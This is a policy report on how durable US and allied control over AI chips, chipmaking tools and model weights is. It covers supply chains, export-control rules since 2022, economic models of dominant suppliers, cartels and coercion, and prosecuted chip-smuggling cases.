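# How long control over AI chips and model weights can last

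## What is controlled, who controls it, and what would count as lasting control

An AI chip is a processor that carries out very large numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Developers link thousands of these chips to train an AI model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful answers. They then use more chips to run the finished model for users. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model without having trained it.

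A few firms and governments control the best chips, the machines for making them, and the weights of the strongest models. In this report, a holder is any actor that controls a scarce input, and a rival is anyone the holder wants to keep from that input or anyone who wants to stop depending on the holder. Since October 2022 the United States has used its position to keep advanced chips from China, and most of the evidence on how long such control can last comes from that dispute. Holders also include cloud companies that ration their chips and AI developers that keep their weights from competitors.

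### Chips and weights

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for games. GPUs suit AI because the work is mostly multiplying grids of numbers, which a GPU can split across many small cores (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). This processing capacity is usually called compute. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 design) that would give the same capacity.

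Compute is scarce because demand grows faster than chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI, doubles every 1.43 years. They cite estimates that the computing needs of large models double every 6 to 10 months. A developer who keeps pace therefore needs between 1.6 and 3.6 times as many chips every seventeen months, even though each new chip is twice as fast. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) reported that a large model would cost at least 33 times as much to build on chips from older production processes as on the leading chips of the time.

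Weights are expensive to make for the same reason. Vipra and Myers West thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, probably cost more than $100 million to train. Once the weights exist, though, only secrecy keeps them scarce. Developers of closed models sell answers over the internet and keep the weights on servers they control, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download.

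A chip is a physical object that a factory has to make, a carrier has to ship, and a data centre has to power and cool. Its owner has to replace it when it fails or falls too far behind newer chips. A holder of control can watch or refuse each of these steps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes compute as detectable, because training needs large installations and a lot of power; excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply chips; and quantifiable, because operations per second give a rough measure of what a stock of chips can do. Data, algorithms and trained models lack this combination of properties.

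A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, and no inspection can prove that someone who once had a copy has deleted every duplicate. Smuggling each new batch of chips across a border takes about as much effort as the last, whereas a single leak of a weights file can permanently end the holder's exclusive possession of that model. The damage is limited because the thief still needs compute to run the model, and the model becomes outdated as its original developer trains better ones.

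### From design to data centre

Most stages of making an AI chip have very few suppliers. Nvidia, a US company, dominates design. Its US competitors AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap, but Del Sozzo and colleagues judge the gain too small to shift the market much. Google and some other large buyers also design chips for their own use. Designers lay out circuits with specialised software, much of it from the US firms Cadence and Synopsys.

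The finished designs go to a fabrication plant, or fab. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates this step and makes Nvidia's recent chips on processes tailored to them. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate HBM. Memory has improved more slowly than processing. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory size and speed on Nvidia's chips double every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

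Packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC does much of this work for AI chips, alongside specialist assembly and test companies. This step matters more than it used to because single pieces of silicon are now close to the largest area a lithography machine can print. Since its Blackwell generation of 2024, Nvidia has joined more than one piece to make a single GPU.

Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light, has the narrowest supply of all. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) notes that the Dutch firm ASML is the world's only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest features. ASML also makes the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines on which Chinese fabs rely. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists the main suppliers of the other equipment as Tokyo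 Electron in Japan and Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA in the United States. Cymer, a US company, makes light sources for lithography.

Data centre owners are at the far end of the chain. In 2023 Vipra and Myers West described Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the dominant firms in cloud computing, a position that let them decide who could rent scarce chips. Comparisons between countries are rougher. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, a podcast conversation of October 2026, the analyst Aqib Zakaria put the US stock at more than 30 million H100e. He put China's at perhaps one million in Chinese-designed chips, with almost another million available to Chinese users in data centres in Southeast Asia. Zakaria called everyone's numbers hazy, and an error of several million would not be surprising. On these figures, the US has about fifteen times as much computing power as Chinese users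 can reach at home and in Southeast Asia combined. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that the research firm TrendForce projects domestic chips will take half of China's AI chip sales in 2026.

No country controls the whole chip supply chain. The United States leads in chip design, design software and several kinds of chipmaking tools, but the most advanced fabs are in Taiwan, most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korean firms, and EUV lithography machines come from the Netherlands. US control over chips therefore depends on laws that apply abroad or on cooperation from allies.

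### How an export licence works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. An exporter first looks for the product on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods with both civilian and military uses. For AI chips the main test is total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second times the number of bits in each operation. The exporter then checks the destination, the intended use and the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that may not receive controlled goods without a licence.

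If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies and BIS decides under a policy it has already announced, which may be to presume approval, presume denial or judge case by case. A licence can also carry conditions. For certain chips bound for China, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps shipments of a product at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States, and requires the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users.

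Companies can adapt to both technical thresholds and lists of restricted firms. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes how Nvidia responded when BIS restricted its A100 and H100 chips in October 2022. Nvidia cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used the H800. When BIS restricted those chips a year later, Nvidia brought out the H20. The Entity List has a similar weakness because it covers only named companies. Huawei, a Chinese technology firm on the list, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with US suppliers.

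American rules also apply to goods that never enter the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that under the foreign direct product rule, a product made wholly abroad with no American parts can still fall under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it is made with American-designed equipment. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can meet that test. In December 2024 BIS extended its rules to many kinds of foreign chipmaking equipment that contain even one US-origin chip, and told companies to presume that all such equipment contains one. Under the rules described in the National Law Review, a controlled foreign-made chip stays controlled after someone builds it into a foreign-made server.

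But a legal claim over a Dutch machine does not give the US control of it. BIS exempted countries that align their own controls with US policy, which is partly an admission that it needs their cooperation. In November 2026 the Dutch government rejected the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would give allies 150 days to match US restrictions on DUV machines or face US enforcement against their firms.

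### The controls since October 2022

Up to September 2025 the dates below follow the Congressional Research Service, except where a line names another source.

- **October 2022:** BIS requires licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and restricts Americans from helping Chinese fabs make certain chips, as Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) records.
- **January 2023:** BIS extends the controls to Macau.
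- **During 2023:** The Netherlands adds its own controls on DUV machines, according to IO+.
- **October 2023:** BIS restricts the A800 and H800, and applies licence rules to companies abroad that have Chinese parents.
- **October 2024:** BIS opens a scheme of advance approval to data centres around the world.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds HBM and more chipmaking tools, widens the foreign direct product rule and lists 140 more entities.
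- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models, and a separate rule on the checks that fabs and packagers must make.
- **Spring 2025:** BIS requires a licence for the H20, and announces in May that it will drop the Diffusion Rule.
- **July and August 2025:** BIS permits H20 sales to China, with 15 per cent of the proceeds to go to the US government.
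- **September 2025:** BIS withdraws advance approval from named Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China, effective at the end of the year.
- **November 2025:** Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspends, until 9 November 2026 unless it extends the pause, a rule that carried its restrictions over to affiliates of listed companies.
- **December 2025:** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a payment to the US government, as described in Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).
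- **January 2026:** BIS moves certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- **April 2026:** Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postpones a 13 April deadline in the rule for fabs and packagers.
- **November 2026:** BIS restricts large-scale remote computing for Chinese companies, requires licences for chips going to five more countries and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, with effect from 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

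Until January 2025, nearly every change tightened the controls. Since then, BIS has tightened some and loosened others, sometimes within a few months, so a forecast should not assume that the present rules will stay fixed. The one attempt to require licenses for exporting model weights ended without BIS enforcing it.

### Profit, denial and the measures of durability

A holder seeking profit wants to sell to its rival, though it may charge a high price or offer a weaker version. A holder trying to deny the rival access refuses to sell at any price, and every chip that gets through is a failure. Nvidia's chips for China are an example of seeking profit, and the October 2022 controls are an example of denial.

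Firms and states can each use control both to make money and to deny others access. An AI developer that hides its weights from competitors is denying them access, even if its final purpose is profit. When the US government takes a share of chip sales to China, it acquires a financial interest in sales that its own rules were meant to restrict. Some former officials object that such deals trade national security decisions for revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service.

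Firms and states differ in their means of control. A firm controls its product through contracts, prices and secrecy, but a government can overrule it. A state has law and penalties, but it owns few of the chips or machines and has to act through companies whose interests differ from its own. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that Nvidia built software that can detect which country a chip is in, and that it opposed a bill that would make such checks compulsory.

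Control can be more or less durable, and three measures capture most of this: the share of the input withheld from the rival, how far the rival is set back, and the yearly cost of maintaining both.

The share withheld is 1 − *A*/*D*, where *D* is the compute the rival would have had without the control and *A* is the compute it can actually use, from smuggling, rental, licensed purchases and its own factories. A rival that would have had 10 million H100e and has 2 million has had 80 per cent withheld. *A* is hard to count, and nobody can observe *D* because it depends on what the rival would have chosen to buy. The fifteen-to-one gap in the ChinaTalk figures therefore does not measure what controls have withheld, because China might have had the smaller stock even without them. For the weights of any one model, the share withheld is close to all or nothing.

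Lag is the time a rival needs to match what the holder could already do. A lag figure is meaningful only if it specifies what the rival is matching, since a country can trail by many years in chipmaking and by much less in the models it trains. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that changes in US policy could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. If performance doubles every 1.43 years, that would shorten the lag from about six and a half years to about two and a half. This conversion is crude, because gains in 16-bit arithmetic may not match gains on the measure the rules use, and because a rival can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them and paying for the extra power.

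The yearly burden of a control includes inspectors, prosecutions, lost sales, retaliation and strained alliances, and it often falls on someone other than the holder who gains. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing its machines in China could cut the firm's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, IO+ reports. This burden can also end a control. In May 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell in China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to US firms.

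The lag a holder needs depends on what it wants the time for. Ansari discusses proposals to build usage meters into AI chips so that governments could verify a treaty, and cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. Control over chip manufacturing would have to last five and a half to eight years to be useful for that plan. A firm that only wants to reach customers first might need only one year.

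## The economics of withholding a scarce input

How long a supplier of a scarce input keeps its power over buyers depends on how quickly they can learn to need less of the input and how quickly other producers can learn to make it. Because both take time, a supplier can have great power over its buyers this year and lose most of it within a decade.

### A dominant supplier and its fringe

Suppose one holder supplies most of a market and many small producers, which economists call the fringe, supply the rest. No small producer can move the price alone, but together they produce more when it rises. The holder picks a price, the fringe sells what it can at that price, and the holder serves the remaining buyers, whose demand is called residual demand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The "Dominant Firm" and a Competitive Fringe* diagrams residual demand as the gap between total demand and the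 fringe's supply.

Let *s* be the holder's share of sales. Let *d* be the percentage by which total purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent, and *f* the percentage by which fringe output grows. In a market of 100 units, the holder sells 100*s*. If the price goes up by 1 per cent, buyers take *d* fewer units and the fringe makes (1 − *s*)*f* more. The holder loses both amounts, so the percentage of its own sales that it loses is

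(*d* + (1 − *s*)*f*) / *s*

This is the holder's residual elasticity. The values below are illustrative and nobody has estimated them for AI chips.

| Situation | *s* | *d* | *f* | Residual elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short run | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Long run, only the fringe adapts | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Long run, only buyers adapt | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.72 |
| Long run, both adapt | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.0 |
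| Long run, after the fringe has grown | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

In the short run, if the holder raises its price by 10 per cent, it sells about 6 per cent less. Its revenue rises and its production costs fall, so it has good reason to raise the price again. In the long run, the same increase reduces the quantity sold by about 20 per cent, an elasticity of 2.0. A seller that maximises profit sets its margin, as a fraction of the price, at one divided by the elasticity. At 2.0 the margin is half the price, which is still very profitable, but raising the price further would reduce profit. At 4.5 the margin falls to 22 per cent.

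The elasticities rise with time because buyers and fringe producers need time to adjust. A company that has designed its data centre and software around one chip will pay a very high price for the next delivery. Given a few years, it can rewrite the software, train smaller models or drop projects that are no longer profitable. Fringe producers are also slow to increase supply, because a new fab takes years to build.

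The middle rows matter for the rest of this subject. At a 90 per cent share, the fringe is so small that even a large percentage increase in its output adds few units. The holder's early loss of power comes mostly from buyers finding ways to use less of the input. Substitute production becomes important later, once the fringe has grown enough to cut into the holder's share.

A firm with a large market share can therefore have little market power. John Mayo and his co-authors used this approach to study AT&T's interstate long-distance service after the company gave up its local telephone networks. They estimated how strongly buyers and competing carriers responded to price, combined those estimates with market shares, and concluded that AT&T lacked significant market power. Whether a chip supplier with a large share could also lack market power depends on *f*, which will stay low for a long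 time for a competitor that must first build a fab or the machines for one.

### Several holders acting together

The formula assumes a single holder, but the United States depends on several allies to withhold chips, and each could gain in the short run by selling what the others withhold. Economists have studied the same temptation in cartels, groups of firms that agree to restrict output or raise prices.

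In the simplest version, *n* identical firms charge the monopoly price and split the profit equally. In any period, one of them can undercut the others slightly and take the whole profit for itself. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything from then on. Let *δ* be the discount factor, which is the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period. A firm that stays loyal earns 1/*n* of the monopoly profit in every period, worth 1/(*n*(1 − *δ*)) of one period's profit in total. A firm that cheats gets one period's profit, once. Loyalty pays only if

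*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and ten need 0.9.

A "period" is the time it takes the other firms to notice cheating and respond. If firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year and detect cheating after one year, *δ* is 0.91 and up to eleven firms can sustain the agreement. If detection takes five years, *δ* falls to 0.62 and only two can. Doubt about the agreement's future also lowers *δ*. With detection after one year and a one-in-five chance each year that the agreement will lapse anyway, *δ* is 0.73, enough for three firms. The US government has several times reversed its own chip rules within months, and an ally deciding whether to give up sales has to take that into account.

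Assuming an equal split also makes real coalitions look more stable than they are. A member with a share *a* of the joint gain needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *a* to keep cooperating, so the partner with the smallest share is the first to find cheating worthwhile. This puts the Netherlands in an awkward position, because ASML would lose a good deal of revenue from a policy that Washington sees as mostly benefiting the United States.

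Levenstein and Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) reviewed the evidence and found that cartels last about five years on average. Many collapse within a year, many others last between five and ten years, and a few last for decades. A set of 42 international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s lasted an average of 5.4 years, with a standard deviation of 4.7 years. Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* gives an average of eight years for the 1990s cartels in a later sample by Levenstein and Suslow.

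Secret cheating, the subject of most cartel theory, is a minor cause of collapse in the histories of individual cartels. In the nineteen industries for which Levenstein and Suslow compiled case studies, entry by outsiders was the main cause in just over a third of the episodes. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter, typically when conditions changed and members could not agree on new shares. War ended 15 per cent, legal action a little over 10 per cent, and cheating fewer than 10 per cent. In larger statistical samples, internal conflict accounts for between 24 and 59 per cent of breakdowns, but these figures combine cheating with open disagreement.

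Outsiders also become more likely to enter the market over time, because high prices give them a motive and entry takes years. Levenstein and Suslow cite Andrew Dick's work on American export cartels, which found that a cartel in its tenth year was 28 to 48 per cent more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth. But cartels that re-form after a failure tend to last longer, because their members have learnt how to monitor one another and renegotiate.

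Levenstein and Suslow's later *Breaking up is Hard to Do* found that cartels were less likely to break up if they had a plan for handling changes in demand, and more likely to if they retaliated against suspected cheats. "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels," they wrote. If the same is true of governments, a bill that threatens allied toolmakers with American penalties is a sign of a weak coalition.

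That condition may not hold. Levenstein and Suslow left out state-run cartels such as OPEC, because states want stability and influence as well as profit and have different means of enforcement. Their samples also miss undiscovered cartels, and many record how long an agreement existed on paper rather than how long it had any effect. Still, state backing probably helps cartels last, since the longest average duration in any of the large samples, ten years, was for Japanese export cartels with active government support.

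### Refusing to sell at any price

Cartels want to sell. A holder that practises denial doesn't, and this changes the rival's decision about whether to build its own supply.

Suppose a country needs one million chips over five years. It can buy them, or it can spend $10 billion on a factory and then make each chip for $20,000. Including the factory, each domestic chip would cost $30,000. A seller seeking profit can therefore charge $29,000, and the country will buy the chips instead of building the factory. Economists call this limit pricing, and a patient seller can use it to keep a customer dependent for as long as the seller's own costs stay lower.

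If the holder refuses to sell, a country has no import price to weigh against the cost of building its own chips. Its alternative to building is having no chips, so building makes sense whenever it costs less than a chip is worth to the country. If a chip is worth $50,000 to it, building makes sense at $30,000 and would still make sense at $49,000.

Refusal is also hard to reverse. Once the factory is built, the $10 billion is already spent, and the country will run the factory as long as imported chips cost more than $20,000. A holder that changes its mind after five years must charge less than that to win its customer back. The fear of refusal can have some of the same effect. A factory started only after the cut-off will deliver nothing for years, so a buyer who expects to be refused starts building early.

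A holder can respond by making home production more expensive. Suppose it also withholds the best production machines, and the cost of making each chip at home rises from $20,000 to $45,000. Including $10,000 per chip for the factory, a home-made chip now costs $55,000, more than the $50,000 it is worth, so the country goes without. This is why it makes economic sense to control chipmaking tools as well as chips. Withholding only the chips gives the rival a protected home market and leaves it free to fill that market. The weak point is the assumption that a chip is worth only $50,000. A government that wants chips for its army, or as insurance against the next embargo, may value them far above any commercial figure.

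If a holder sells chips to its rival at the limit price, just low enough to make developing an alternative unprofitable, the rival stays dependent for longer but can use the chips it buys. If the holder refuses to sell, the rival is short of chips now but has the strongest reason to develop its own supply. The better choice depends on when the holder most needs the advantage. Smuggling makes the two options less distinct, because a rival that has been refused can still buy some chips, usually at a high price.

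### Coercion and the target's defences

Political scientists came to the same problem through the study of sanctions. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, disputed the belief that globalisation spreads power out, arguing that many networks grow unevenly and route most traffic through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut an adversary off. They called cutting an adversary off the chokepoint effect. Their two cases were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

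On this account, the state needs legal authority over the hub and institutions able to use it, not just favorable geography. Farrell and Newman thought the resulting imbalances between states would last, but they also raised the possibility that states would overuse this power and that targets would respond.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, define the power a hub gives its holder as the difference between what a target earns if it meets the holder's demands and keeps its access, and what it earns if it refuses and loses access. The holder can demand concessions worth up to that difference. It can widen the difference by making its own product more attractive or the alternatives worse. The target can defend itself by raising what it would earn after a refusal, either by subsidising a home-made alternative or by limiting how much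 its firms buy from the holder.

Power in this theory rises steeply as the holder approaches complete control, and Clayton and colleagues stress the difference between supplying 95 per cent of an input and supplying 85 per cent. A rough calculation with the kind of production function they use, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 3 between inputs, shows that a target's input costs rise to about 4.5 times their original level if it loses a holder with a 95 per cent share. With an 85 per cent share, the multiple is about 2.6. A ten-point drop from 50 to 40 per cent only lowers the multiple from 1.4 to 1.3. The first few percentage points of home production therefore protect the target most. The calculation assumes that the target can buy more of the alternative at the going price, which is wrong in the short run for anything made in a fab already running at full capacity.

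Targets may overdo their defences. In the simplest version of the theory, every country cuts itself off from the holder completely, and all of them end up poorer than they would be with neither coercion nor defence. The holder can avoid this by binding itself to rules that limit its threats. On this view, it ends up with more power because other countries keep using its system.

This theory only partly fits chips, because it is about conditional threats, where the target can always give in. A Chinese lab that BIS will not license under any circumstances gains nothing by complying and has every reason to work on alternatives, so American restraint towards other buyers does little to slow it down. The advice about restraint makes more sense for third countries, which can still choose whose chips to build their data centres around, and for the chips that Washington allows Nvidia to sell to China.

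A holder must also decide whom to threaten. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, also from 2026, by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, discusses ASML, which the United States can pressure directly or through the Dutch government. Its worked example concerns a small European country whose firms use Huawei's network equipment. The equipment works better the more firms adopt it, so each firm that drops Huawei makes it a little less useful to the others. Firms ignore this loss to others when deciding whether to give in, so the holder can coerce them one at a time, whereas a government takes the loss into account and resists harder. But the holder can also hurt a government in one industry to make it act in another, which helps when the holder can't directly hurt the firms whose behavior it wants to change.

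Clayton and colleagues expect the holder to gain more from targeting firms when the alternative has stronger economies of scale. They assume a government that does not respond, and they acknowledge that this assumption matters. The Dutch government, however, has responded by rejecting the MATCH Act.

### Why a substitute can stay inferior

Dependence is harder to escape than the discussion above may suggest, mainly because any alternative has to start small. A payment system with few members is of little use to them. A new chip has few programmers writing software for it, and a new fab wastes a lot of silicon before its engineers learn to run it well.

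Learning by doing can preserve a lead for decades. Suppose a producer's unit cost falls by 20 per cent each time its cumulative output doubles. A rival that has made one-sixteenth as many units as the holder is four doublings behind, and its unit costs are about 2.4 times as high. If both double their cumulative output every two years, the rival's unit costs will still be 2.4 times as high in thirty years. The rival can catch up only by growing faster. If it doubles its cumulative output every year while the holder takes two, it will catch up in eight years.

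Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, make a similar case for AI as a whole. Training a leading model has a huge fixed cost and serving one more user costs little, a combination that has long favoured a few large firms. Marty and Warin regard DeepSeek's cheaper training as a marginal saving that leaves the advantages of scale in place. They also report the opposing view, held by Abbott and Marar among others, that such barriers are temporary because better algorithms and well-chosen data let small firms compete with far fewer resources. Generative AI has been a large commercial market only since late 2022, so it is too early to tell whether the barriers are permanent or will last ten years.

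Whether a substitute is inferior may also be the wrong test for the holder. Marty and Warin borrow from competition law the idea of a quasi-essential facility, which a competitor can manage without, but only by offering a worse product. A company whose chips cost 2.4 times as much as the market leader's will go bankrupt if customers are free to choose, unless a state pays the difference. But buyers whom the holder refuses have no such choice. They have to take the domestic product, and their orders give its maker the volume it needs to improve. The argument from scale is therefore strongest where an entire national market is too small to support a producer. That might be true of EUV lithography, where one firm serves the world. It is less convincing for AI chips if domestic designs do take half of China's sales this year.

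### Counting a rival's compute

The routes around a control add up in a simple way:

effective compute = (licensed + rented + smuggled + home-made chips) × efficiency of methods

The bracketed term, *A*, is the compute a rival can use, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). Efficiency is 1 at a chosen starting date and reaches 2 when better methods let a developer get the same result from half the compute.

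The terms in the bracket add, so a holder that closes one route removes only that route's share, and the rival can shift its money to the others. On Aqib Zakaria's rough figures, China's usable compute would fall by nearly half if the United States ended Chinese access to data centres in Southeast Asia and nothing else changed. One doubling of efficiency would make up for that loss.

Efficiency multiplies everything in the bracket, and customs cannot stop it at a border. But it helps a rival less if the holder learns the same methods. When both double their efficiency, the rival reaches any fixed level of capability sooner, so its lag shrinks, but the ratio between the two stays the same.

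A rival accumulates chips over years, which delays the effect of any new rule. If a fifth of its chips wear out or become useless each year, cutting off all new supply today would take about three years to halve its stock.

The bracket leaves out stolen weights and copied answers. A rival that obtains a finished model, or trains its own on that model's outputs, skips some or all of the computing that went into the original. Running the result for many users can still take a lot of chips.

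## Smuggling chips: routes and estimates of volume

Smuggled chips are the hardest part of a rival's supply to count, because smugglers falsify the records of where the chips go. Public knowledge of the trade comes from court filings, reporters' interviews with dealers in China, and statistical estimates based on both.

Most known schemes use diversion, in which a buyer orders servers for a permitted country and then forwards them to China. At the time of these cases, US companies needed no licence to ship Nvidia's chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas divides the journey into four stages: the first purchase, evasion of customs controls, exit from a port, and transshipment through other countries. He identifies eleven tactics and thinks evasion is more common than people suspect, partly because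 smugglers can combine them.

### From the server maker to China

The largest American case concerns three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. False documents naming Company-1 as the end user then allegedly got the orders past Supermicro's compliance staff.

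Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say a logistics firm there repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The defendants, the brokers and Company-1 agreed on quantities and Chinese delivery addresses over encrypted messaging apps.

Company-1 still had to show auditors the servers it had supposedly kept. According to prosecutors, the defendants filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025. They used some of the replicas again for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras filmed the third defendant, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

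Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of what it ordered ended up in China, but the only firm figure they give is at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports nevertheless often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, so neither has been tried. Liaw's trial was due to start on 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, but Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports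 that it was postponed to March 2027. Tom's Hardware also cites reports that the servers went through a Thai company to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

Supermicro itself is not a defendant. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies. After an independent review in August 2026, it added that its current senior management had not known of the scheme (UA.News, *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*).

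### Operation Gatekeeper

Smugglers have also bought chips inside the United States, where sales need no export licence. In October 2024, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu began ordering Nvidia chips from Lenovo through his company Hao Global, which had been inactive for a decade. The Wire China reconstructed what followed from court records.

In his first purchase, Hsu paid $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that hold up to eight GPUs each. He told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

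The second order, worth $55.6 million, was for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. A Hong Kong logistics company wired Hao Global $1.5 million in January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS agents stopped the first 32 boards in Atlanta in February.

The group then switched to warehouses around New York. Investigators allege that Fanyue Gong, who owned a small IT business, had workers cover Nvidia's labels with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN". The shipments, listed as "adapters" in the paperwork, went to Canada and probably on to China. In May 2025, after a tip, BIS quietly removed the chips from a New Jersey warehouse. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and offered an undercover agent a $1 million ransom. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT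 company, allegedly organised a team to inspect the chips before the ransom was due. Agents took the money and detained the goods when three lorries came to collect them.

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. Lenovo says Hsu deceived it, and the court papers contain no sign that the company took part.

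Hsu ordered or tried to order $160.8 million worth of chips and paid $53 million, and prosecutors believe that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the number that arrived at 1,776, based on the plea agreement. That is about a quarter of the roughly 7,000 chips in the original deal, even though the agents had stopped a shipment within five months of the first order.

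### Lui, the Taiwan servers and Megaspeed

In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian firm Earthmade Computer. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China, with the Chinese government among the buyers. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024.

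According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), one of Lui's purchase orders was for 27 servers with H100 chips from a US manufacturer, for about $7.6 million. A packing list shows the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Prosecutors also say two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in 2024. These are all allegations, and the newspaper could not reach Lui for comment.

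In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people, including Supermicro employees, with illegally selling servers to Chinese customers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan as the central figure in a scheme involving 130 of the newer B300 servers, or about 1,000 chips at eight per server. The quantity is small, but the case is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over alleged illegal exports.

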